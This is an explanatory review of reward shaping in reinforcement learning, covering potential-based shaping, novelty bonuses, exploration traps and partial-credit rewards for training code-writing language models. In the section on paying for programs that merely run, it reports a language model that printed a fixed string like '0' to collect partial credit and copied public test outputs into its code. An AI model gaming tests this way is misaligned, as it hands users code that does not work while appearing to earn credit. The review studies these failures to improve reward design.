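If the initial Q-values are 0 and every step carries a 1-point penalty, b is 1, which cancels the penalty. Müller and Kudenko tested this in another grid, using distance to the goal as the potential. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the formula. This held for all three initial values they tried.

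When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, agents using the right b learned very quickly in some runs and not at all in others. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, the shift subtracts 20 from the potential of every non-final state. The potential of a final state must still be zero, so ending an attempt anywhere produces a large positive reward. Some agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier attempt had run out of time.

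The method also worked with neural networks, though less precisely. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent loses a point at each step and the formula gives a b of about 1. Of the values tested, the agent reliably solved the task only with 0 and 1, and it learned the best policies with 1. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns a point for every step it keeps a pole upright, shaping with a b of 0 or below beat learning without shaping, but with positive values performance stayed close to zero.

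When a potential measures gradual progress and γ is below 1, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. For example, if the potential rises from 50 to 50.4 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. Müller and Kudenko reduce this effect by making the potential grow exponentially with progress, but they show that no continuous potential can give the shaping reward the right sign for every small change.

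### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that each state's potential stays fixed, but a designer may want to revise it as the learner gathers evidence about which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the same value for a state's potential when adding it on the agent's arrival and subtracting it on departure, because the middle terms then still cancel.

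Mixing versions of the potential brings the loop back. Suppose the reward for arriving at M uses Φ(M) = 5, but the penalty for leaving uses Φ(M) = 3. Each round trip from S then gains 0.9 × 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8. This can happen by accident in algorithms that store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma explains that updating only the arrival half of a stored reward breaks the cancellation. Updating both halves to the current potential restores it, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after each revision, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it handles these changes.

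Much human advice doesn't come as a potential at all. A person might simply say that moving right or down is usually good. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a changing potential. Their method gives each state and action a potential Φ(s, a) and learns it as if it were a Q-value for the negative of the advice. Once learning settles,

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

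where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The shaping reward therefore reproduces the advice exactly, while having the form that the theorem seems to require.

That should look suspicious, because if any bonus could pass through the conversion unchanged, so could the one that sent the bicycle in circles. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). When a potential depends on the action, it no longer shifts the Q-values of all the actions in a state equally, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing. According to the 2015 proof, adding back the initial potential was enough, so an agent starting with potentials of zero could skip the correction. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent must add back the current potential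 at every step, or it just maximises the task reward plus the advice.

They tested this in a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal. The corrected version settled on the shortest route, but the 2015 method never did, even with much more random exploration. When the adviser instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Helpful advice makes the learned potential increasingly negative, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the moves the adviser recommended.

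### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and, separately, learns Φ from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ was learned from the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt until it reaches 0. From then on the agent acts on the task reward alone, so bad advice can delay learning but can't permanently change the agent's objective.

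In the small grid, PIES found the best route despite the hostile adviser. With good advice, it beat unaided learning slightly in the small grid and more clearly in a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole. The comparison makes PIES look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose how quickly to fade the advice according to its quality. In the small grid, they removed bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed as well.

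Fading also assumes that the agent can manage without help by the time the help ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus was faded to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

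Another approach converts the bonus into potential-based form by giving it as usual and deducting it later. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that this could prevent harmful policies, and sometimes speed up training, in small grid tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored no points when the full deduction came at the end of the attempt. The deduction has to make up for discounting, so at γ = 0.99 a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier requires a deduction about 23,000 times as large. Shorter delays worked better, but even a one-step delay gave lower scores than the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

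### Shaping that depends on actions

The 2025 alternative, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), drops the requirement that shaping add the same total whatever the agent does, and requires only that the bonus never change which actions are best. The agent keeps separate estimates of future game points and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy by game points alone, ADOPS lowers its bonus, only if needed and by just enough, to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises its bonus only if needed to keep it at least as good.

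This allows shaping rewards that no potential could produce, and the agent can keep receiving them until training ends. In 20 runs per method, all three versions of ADOPS scored higher than fading. The version that introduced the corrections gradually also did significantly better than the plain bonus, probably because the estimates behind the corrections are poor early in training. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes that the estimates of both kinds of return are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy. If the agent underestimates how many game points a good action earns, ADOPS will reduce the bonus that might have led the agent to try the action and correct the estimate. The only evidence from a hard task comes from this one game.

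Bahrpeyma's 2026 review explains that, when rewards change during training, the older guarantees cover only a shaping term added to a task reward that stays in place. A learned reward that replaces the task reward, such as a model of human preferences or reward code that a language model rewrites between training runs, needs a separate proof linking it to the original task. If an added potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes those estimates, and Bahrpeyma warns against treating this as proof that the best policies of the original task are unchanged. How fast a potential can change before it destabilises the learner is still an open question.

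## Progress rewards and novelty bonuses that trap exploration

A potential-based shaping reward can't change which policy is best, but a learner may still never find that policy. Rewards for progress often lead the learner into a local optimum, a solution better than all nearby ones but worse than the best. This can happen even when the reward is accurate everywhere, if it leaves out something that determines success.

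### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose an agent starts 5 metres from a goal, and a wall crosses the straight line between them, 1 metre short of the goal. The only way round first leads backwards, to a point 6 metres from the goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from the goal.

Early in training, four rollouts end 1, 1, 2 and 6 metres from the goal. Their mean reward is −2.5, so the two that stopped at the wall score 1.5 above the mean, and the one that started along the detour scores 3.5 below it. The update therefore makes the detour less likely, although it is the only way to the goal. After enough updates, every rollout ends at the wall. Small changes to the policy then lower the reward, so learning stops.

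Reaching the goal still earns the most reward here, unlike in the bicycle example, where riding in circles earned more. The distances are also all correct, but the reward is partial feedback that omits the wall. A success-or-failure reward would have given all four rollouts 0 and caused no update. That is better than an update in the wrong direction, because the agent might still try the detour by chance.

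### Searching for new behaviour instead of the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested a search that ignores the goal. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the highest-scoring candidates in a population with small random changes. Each candidate was a neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal.

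One version of the search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Another scored only novelty, defined as the average distance between the robot's final position x and the k nearest final positions of other robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest final position among those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots that scored high on novelty. A robot scores low if it stops in a crowded dead end and high if it reaches an empty part of the maze, however far it is from the goal. A third version chose robots at random.

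| Maze | Distance to goal | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, robots must pass through areas much further from the goal than the dead ends are, and rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection.

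Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. A robot could then wander into the empty space outside and keep finding new places to stop without learning anything about the maze. Even in the closed maze, the designers supplied some knowledge of the task when they defined novelty by the robot's final position.

They also varied how much the novelty score recorded about each robot. With a four-by-four grid that distinguished only 16 final positions, novelty search still solved the hard maze, though it took about three times as many evaluations. When the score compared robots only by their distance from the goal, it solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Distance can take far more than 16 values, but it doesn't distinguish a robot on the right route from one in a dead end if both are equally far from the goal. The coarse grid loses more detail but keeps this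 distinction, which the search needs.

Later evolutionary methods, called quality-diversity algorithms, combine novelty with performance. MAP-Elites, published in 2015, divides behaviour into categories and keeps the best candidate in each, so a robot on the detour doesn't have to compete with one at the wall.

### Robots that learned not to touch the box

A progress reward can also trap an agent even when no wall blocks its path. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The standard binary reward was −1 at every step until the object was close enough to its target, and 0 once it was.

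DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm, failed all three tasks with this reward because it almost never succeeded by chance. Hindsight experience replay (HER) let it learn from its failures. When an attempt left the box in the wrong place, the algorithm stored the attempt a second time as if that place had been the target. The relabelled attempt counted as a success, so the network learned from it how to move a box to that spot. With HER, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

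The researchers then tried several rewards based on the distance between object and target in place of the binary reward. Some penalised the remaining distance and others rewarded each reduction in it. None led to success on any task, with or without HER. Rescaling the rewards, limiting the penalty for large distances and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either. The rewards for reducing distance resemble potential-based shaping, but they replaced the task reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

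Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the distance reward differs greatly from the condition for success. Their best distance reward was minus the squared distance, so moving a box from 30 centimetres away to 10 improves the score by 0.08, while moving it from 10 to 5 improves it by only 0.0075. But the pushing task counted a box within 7 centimetres as a success, so only the second move turns a failure into a success.

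Second, distance rewards penalise clumsy attempts. A robot that can't yet control the box will often knock it further away. In some runs, the robot learned to leave the box alone, so it had no chance to become more skilful.

Plain DDPG failed with both sparse and dense rewards, so this experiment does not show that sparse rewards are better, as is sometimes claimed. The binary reward worked only with HER, which uses more information about each attempt than a distance reward does because it requires the object's exact final position. HER uses that position to create new training examples, so the agent learns about a different target from a push that missed the original one, instead of being penalised for it.

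In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) found the same avoidance in a task where the agent switches pixels on a blank 13-by-13 grid to reproduce a picture. Distance from the goal is the number of wrong pixels, and the agent can reach the goal without ever increasing it. But if the picture has 10 pixels switched on, a random switch on the blank grid is wrong 94% of the time. Agents trained on this distance soon learned not to switch pixels at all. In a Minecraft building task, an agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts.

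### Using a second attempt to find the trap

If a designer knew where the trap was, a penalty for ending there would solve the problem. Trott and colleagues estimate its location from the learner's own behaviour. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal g, and treats the place where each attempt ends as a place for the other to avoid. An attempt that reaches the goal gets 1. One that ends in state s, while its sibling ends in state ḡ, gets

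min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

where d is distance. Ending near the goal still raises the reward, but so does ending far from the sibling. Suppose that in the earlier maze the end of the detour attempt is 6 metres from the dead end at the wall:

| Where the two attempts end | Distance reward | Sibling Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the wall | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| One at the wall, one on the detour | −1 and −6 | 0 and 0 |
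| One at the goal, one at the wall | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |

Once most attempts end at the wall, another attempt that ends there usually gets −1, while one that ends on the detour gets 0. The algorithm also excludes from the update the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance ε of its sibling. Otherwise the policy would keep learning from the attempts most likely to be in the trap. As the agent learns the task, the sibling usually ends at the goal. The two distances then cancel and failures get 0, so the agent is back to the original success-or-failure reward, with no need for a schedule to fade out the distance terms.

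In a two-dimensional maze with several dead ends, Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs. The same learner with a plain distance reward failed in every run, and HER succeeded in one of five. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, Sibling Rivalry again succeeded in every run, while the learner with the distance reward always failed. HER learned the pixel task quickly, so that task didn't need a distance reward.

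The method requires a simulator or laboratory where the agent can attempt the same task twice. It also works less reliably as distance becomes a worse guide. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the route scores worse than the dead end, success depended on a careful choice of ε.

### Rewarding an agent for novelty

Novelty search discards the task reward, but reinforcement learning agents usually receive it plus a weighted novelty bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compares three common ways to compute the bonus.

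The oldest novelty bonus uses counts. If the agent has visited a state N times, the bonus is 1/√N, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. In a video game, almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so exact counts would make almost every screen look new. Pseudo-counts solve this with a model that estimates how probable each screen is. If the estimate for a screen rises sharply after the model trains on it once more, the screen must have been unfamiliar, and the method assigns it a low count.

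The second way uses prediction error. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) trains a network to predict the main features of the next state from the current state and the action. The bonus is the squared error, which should shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a part of the environment.

Random network distillation (RND) also uses prediction error, but it trains a network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The trained network predicts this output well for screens like those it has already seen and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty.

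Bonuses based on prediction error suffer from the noisy TV problem. If a maze contains a television showing random static, no network can learn to predict the next frame, so the bonus never shrinks, and the agent may earn more by watching than by exploring. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television with a remote control in a simulated maze, and it greatly slowed an agent learning from prediction error. RND removes one source of the problem, because its target depends only on the current screen, but a supply of new images can still keep its bonus high. The empty space outside Lehman and Stanley's open maze had a similar effect, because it provided endless novelty unrelated to the task.

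### Why success on one game did not carry over

Novelty bonuses became popular largely because of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a pseudo-count bonus visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level in 50 million frames, while the same agent without the bonus visited two.

Ali Taïga and colleagues asked whether such gains extended to other games. Earlier papers had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made their bonuses hard to compare. The researchers therefore tested every bonus with the same algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames of training. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for the other games.

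On Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration, which takes occasional random actions. The 2016 pseudo-count method reached about 5,000 points, matching the newer bonuses. But on five of the six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on one of these five, Gravitar, ε-greedy did much better. Some earlier progress on these games probably came from better learning algorithms, not from the bonuses.

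When points are already easy to find, a novelty bonus mostly diverts the agent from earning them. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in every easier game except Seaquest, while ICM and RND only matched ε-greedy.

The comparison shows that a bonus weight chosen for one game can't be relied on in another. It doesn't rule out novelty bonuses working across many games. Tuning on each game separately might have helped, and the version of RND tested left out other techniques that had contributed to its original results.

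Agents have since become much better at these games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to exceed a standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari benchmark. It trained a family of policies with different amounts of novelty bonus and learned which ones to use during training. Go-Explore, published in *Nature* in 2021, played Montezuma's Revenge by saving promising states and returning to them before exploring further.

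### Letting the task reward set the weight

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight of the novelty bonus during training. They illustrate the problem with a map that has task rewards along the top and a long corridor along the bottom. At the start everything is new, so an agent can collect bonuses all along the corridor and never reach the task rewards, even though these are easy to find.

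Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), maximises task reward plus bonus under the constraint that the resulting policy earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Since nobody knows that best score in advance, EIPO trains two policies together. One maximises only the task reward and serves as the standard of comparison. The other, the mixed policy, maximises

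(1 + α) · task reward + bonus

When the mixed policy falls behind on task reward, α rises:

α ← α − η · (task return of mixed policy − task return of task-only policy)

Here η is a small step size. If the mixed policy earns 80 points, the task-only policy earns 100 and η is 0.01, α rises by 0.2. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls and the bonus counts for relatively more. When neither policy has scored any points, as happens early in Montezuma's Revenge, their returns are equal, so the constraint doesn't limit the mixed policy and it can follow the bonus.

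EIPO alternates between two policies, switching when progress stalls, and uses the attempts of one to improve the other. Training them separately would take twice as much experience, but sharing attempts works only if the policies stay fairly similar. The task-only policy may also be a poor standard of comparison, because if it is stuck in a local optimum, the mixed policy only has to match a low score.

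Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND bonuses on 61 Atari games. Compared with training on the game score alone, adding the RND bonus in the usual way did far better on Montezuma's Revenge and far worse on James Bond. EIPO matched the better method in both games and beat both methods in some others.

In 2024, Lee, Hong and Agrawal extended the approach to hand-designed rewards with HEPO (heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation). HEPO requires the policy to earn at least as much task reward as one trained on the hand-designed reward alone, a standard that is easier to measure than the unknown best score. In simulated robot tasks, HEPO performed well even when non-experts had written the rewards.

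### Progress signals that helped

Progress signals can work very well when they mark steps that the task requires. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated surgical robots on tasks such as picking up a needle. An attempt that grasps and lifts the needle before dropping it gets the same sparse reward as one that never touches it.

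The method gives a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, a series of pictures from each recorded attempt. The model identifies the furthest phase the robot reached, such as "grasp" or "lift", and when the robot first reached it. A grasp receives a total reward of 0.2 and a lift 0.55, spread over the steps around the time the phase was first reached. The learner then trains on a mixture of these recordings and its own new attempts, which still receive only the sparse reward. Grasping the needle repeatedly adds no reward, so the robot can't accumulate reward by repeating a loop the way the bicycle did.

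| Feedback | Mean success on five simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 12.3% |
| One scalar rating per attempt | 27.9% |
| Score for how well images match a task description | 52.1% |
| Furthest phase and first arrival | 75.2% |
| The same, with true phases from the simulator | 88.6% |

These methods differ in more than the form of their feedback. In a separate experiment with longer training, Liuchen and colleagues kept the vision-language model, pictures and learning algorithm the same and changed only the model's output. Scalar ratings led to 76.8% success, and phases with arrival times to 84.2%. The gain was 20 percentage points on a tube-insertion task, but only 3 to 6 points on each of the others. The format of the feedback therefore seems to explain only a small part of the large gap in the main comparison.

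In the needle task, rewarding the learner for a phase without telling it when the phase happened lowered the full method's result from 86.8% to 56.2%. On a real robot arm, a policy trained with phases and arrival times picked up a block in 18 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 11 when trained with a scalar score for every video frame, and in 6 when the phase credit was spread evenly over the whole attempt.

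The recordings in the main comparison came from a policy trained with a hand-designed dense reward, so the method still depended indirectly on such a reward. Feedback about partial progress is useful only if some attempts make progress. In another set of runs, average success was 84.8% with recordings from the dense-reward policy, 73.3% with recordings from a policy trained on sparse reward, and 33.7% with recordings of random movement.

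Dense reward can also save time without improving the final result. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal into a chosen alignment by looking at its X-ray diffraction pattern. The dense reward at step t was

100 · (previous angle from target − new angle) / (starting angle · √t)

plus 100 for reaching the target. The sparse version gave −1 per step and the same 100 at the end. Agents with the sparse reward learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end of training.

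The dense formula has a loophole. Because of the √t, an agent earns slightly more by moving towards the target than it loses by moving back one step later. An agent that starts 30 degrees away and rocks back and forth by 10 degrees for 50 steps would collect about 18 points. Going straight to the target earns about 76 points plus the final 100, so the loophole isn't worth using. The simulated crystal can also turn directly towards its target from almost any position, so the agent rarely has to move away from the target first.

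## Partial credit for partly correct answers

A program that passes eight of ten tests seems closer to working than one that passes two, and the tests already exist and take little compute to run. Several teams have therefore trained language models on the pass rate instead of a binary reward for passing every test. Some report large gains from this partial credit, while others found that it made no difference or taught the model to cheat.

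### Pass rate against all-or-nothing

Li and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, changing only the reward. They trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 contest-style Python problems. At each of 768 updates, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. They used no KL penalty, so under the binary reward, if the 16 programs for a problem were all incorrect, they had no effect on the model.

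They measured success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. These are the averages on 403 new problems at the end of training:

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
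| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model clearly did better at first with the pass-rate reward than with the binary reward, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was weaker under RLOO, probably because RLOO doesn't magnify small differences in partial credit as GRPO does.

With 16 attempts per problem, models trained on binary rewards scored about two points higher than those trained on pass rates in all four comparisons. Partial credit may make a model's attempts less varied, which would explain the gap, but the evidence is thin. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained on binary rewards and 8 only by the one trained on pass rates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are stronger evidence that the pass rate brought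 no lasting gain than that it did harm.

Two refinements didn't help the DeepSeek model either. Giving harder tests more weight led to a pass@1 of 40.4%, compared with 40.6% for the binary reward. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward afterwards also led to 40.6%.

The pass rate did provide plenty of extra signal. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and nearly half the programs scored between 0 and 1. If tests for the same problem had usually passed or failed together, the pass rate would have been almost as sparse as the binary reward.

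### Which way the updates pointed

To find out what the model learned from these scores, Li and colleagues used a gradient probe, which checks whether an update makes a known correct program more likely. They took the DeepSeek model from early in training and chose 392 problems on which all 16 of its programs had failed. For each problem, a stronger model supplied a correct program y*. The researchers then applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 failures,

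θ′ = θ + η · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the i-th failed program, Aᵢ is its advantage and η is a small step size. Finally, they measured how the log-probability of the correct program had changed:

Δ = log π_θ′(y*) − log π_θ(y*)

Δ clustered tightly around zero, whereas it would usually be positive if partial credit led towards full solutions. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group, Δ became clearly positive under both rewards.

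The probe's design partly produces that contrast, because the second update reinforces a program almost identical to y*. An update might also move the model towards a different correct program that the probe doesn't measure. But partial credit should help most when the binary reward causes no update, and in that situation the probe measured almost no movement towards a solution.

Probing the failed programs one at a time showed why. In many groups, reinforcing or penalising some of them made the correct program more likely, while doing the same to others made it less likely, and the effects largely cancelled out.

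One of the problems gives a grid of whole numbers. For each cell, a program must find the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on the rest, because the product can become enormous. Another program took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because it contained a logical error. The pass-rate reward gave the first program a higher score, although the second was easier to turn into a solution.

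To see how common this was, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, compare every failed program with the correct one. It labelled some nearly correct, and others unproductive because they used the wrong algorithm, were too slow or exploited the tests. In 225 of the 392 groups, at least one unproductive program had a positive advantage and at least one nearly correct program had a negative one.

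This figure depends heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 assigned the labels, the figure fell from 57% of groups to between 21% and 27%, depending on the instructions. The criterion is also easy to meet, since a group of 16 programs needs only one of each kind, and even a fairly good progress measure would produce some such pairs.

A second measure varied less across judges and instructions. In groups with both kinds of program, the best unproductive program passed more tests than the best nearly correct one 29% to 37% of the time. The pass rate therefore contains some information about progress, but it often ranks the wrong program first.

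These results all come from small models, contest problems and algorithms without a critic (a second network that predicts returns). The experiments also used the same training settings for every reward, so separate tuning might have helped the pass rate.

### Paying for programs that merely run

Partial credit did more obvious damage in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains models to program in less common languages. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to program in Lua. A correct program earned 1, and a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2.

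The model soon exploited the 0.2 reward. It often introduced its answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On new problems from the Codeforces contest site, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on the binary reward. The gap on a second benchmark was smaller (18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%) and means little by itself, because other runs with the binary reward scored as low as 19.9%.

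A short calculation shows why printing "0" was so attractive. Suppose a serious attempt is correct with probability p and crashes with probability q. Its expected reward is

p + 0.2 · (1 − p − q)

while printing "0" always earns 0.2. The trivial program therefore pays better whenever p is less than a quarter of q. If 60% of serious attempts crash, at least 15% must be correct before trying is worthwhile. A correct program still earns the highest reward, but a model that can't yet write one reliably does better by giving up.

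Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, the examples printed in the problem statement. The model learned to copy the expected outputs into its program. They settled on the binary reward.

Agentica and Together AI chose a binary reward for DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter programming model, for a similar reason. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, it stops the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple edge cases. This is a reason for the design, not an experimental result. A binary reward doesn't prevent cheating if the tests are poor. The developers excluded problems with flawed or missing tests because these produced misleading rewards.

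In *SecureCodeRL*, by contrast, Sijwali and Saha (2026) gave any program that ran and printed something at least 0.6 out of 1 for function. Printing "0" therefore got three times as much credit as in the Lua experiment. They report that partial credit helped, but their best model passed at least one test on only one of 20 problems, and they didn't train a comparison model on a binary reward.

### Giving hard tests more weight

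The pass rate counts every test equally, although most tests may be easy. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a large set of contest problems. On 53% of them, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests in over 80% of its attempts before any training. A program can therefore raise its pass rate more by passing easy tests than by solving the hard part of the problem.

Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of roughly

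e^(−2ρ) / (number of tests about as hard as this one)

where ρ is the share of the current group's programs that pass the test. The top of the fraction favours hard tests. The bottom stops a large number of easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones.

Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

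| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number of similar tests | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Only the last score puts B ahead. It is unclear whether this ranking is right, since B fails half of the easy tests. The method assumes that passing a hard test is a sign of the right approach. That would be true in the grid problem if the hard tests were the large grids on which the brute-force program ran out of time.

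Wang and colleagues tested these rewards in a setting where the model could make up to four attempts at a problem and saw the test results after each one. The partial credit applied to each attempt separately. On Codeforces problems, the final pass@1 scores were:

| Reward | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Binary, with VeRPO's other changes | 34.7% |
| Pass rate only | 29.4% |
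| Pass rate plus binary | 35.8% |
| Weighted tests only | 37.6% |
| Weighted tests plus binary | 40.4% |

The pass rate alone did worse than the binary reward, which fits the results of Li and colleagues. The full method beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points, but about 3 points came from changes unrelated to partial credit, such as a preference for solving problems in fewer attempts. Adding the plain pass rate to those changes contributed only about 1 point, while adding weighted tests contributed almost 6. When the model had a single attempt per problem, the gain averaged only 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

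Li and colleagues gained nothing from giving hard tests more weight, but they fixed the weights before training and didn't correct for the number of easy tests. VeRPO recalculates the weights for each group, so a test counts for less as the model learns to pass it.

### Counting tests up to the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, changed what counts as partial success. Their reward runs the tests in order, stops at the first failure, and squares the share passed so far:

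reward = (tests passed before the first failure / total tests)²

With ten tests, a program that fails only the first gets a score of 0, although it passes 90% of the tests. One that fails only the last gets 0.81. Squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure makes later tests worth more, so passing the first test adds 0.01 and passing the tenth adds 0.19. This extra weight helps only if the later tests are harder or check something new.

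They trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared three rewards on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems:

| Reward | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Share passed before first failure | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| The same share, squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving partial credit, and squaring the scores added about two more points. Under GRPO, squaring matters only when a group contains at least three different scores. With only two, normalisation produces the same advantages whether or not the scores are squared.

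### Credit for stages of a larger task

Partial credit has also helped on tasks where most early attempts can't be scored. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Each program must load data, train a model and save predictions in the right format. A mistake at any stage can leave it without a score.

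A program that produced no valid submission earned −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completed, such as importing libraries, loading the data or building the model. A program that produced a valid submission earned its competition score instead, usually between −1 and 1. The researchers plotted results for three tasks with and without the stage credit. Average scores rose faster and settled sooner with the credit, and one run without it, on an image task, never produced a valid submission.

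The program reported its progress through printed messages such as "loaded data". If the model being trained had written these messages, it could have earned credit by printing them without doing the work. Yang and colleagues therefore had a separate, unchanging copy of the model add the messages after the program was written.

The reward sizes gave further protection. Completing all five stages without a valid submission earned only 0.5 more than complete failure, while even a poor valid submission earned about 9 more. A 6% chance of a valid submission was therefore worth more than all the stage credit. In the Lua experiment, by comparison, the credit for printing "0" was worth as much as a 20% chance of a correct program.

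### Why the results differ

The sharpest conflict is between Li and colleagues, who found no lasting gain from partial credit, and Fu and colleagues, who found a large one. Both used GRPO without a KL penalty to train models of about the same size on Python contest problems.

The two studies differ in how well the binary reward worked on its own. In the first, the DeepSeek model trained on it eventually solved about 2,700 of the 3,521 training problems at least once, so it had many correct programs to learn from. In the second, training on the binary reward barely improved the model, which left much more room for partial credit to help. The second study also sampled 8 programs per problem instead of 16. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 8 attempts fail in 66% of groups, while all 16 fail in 44%.

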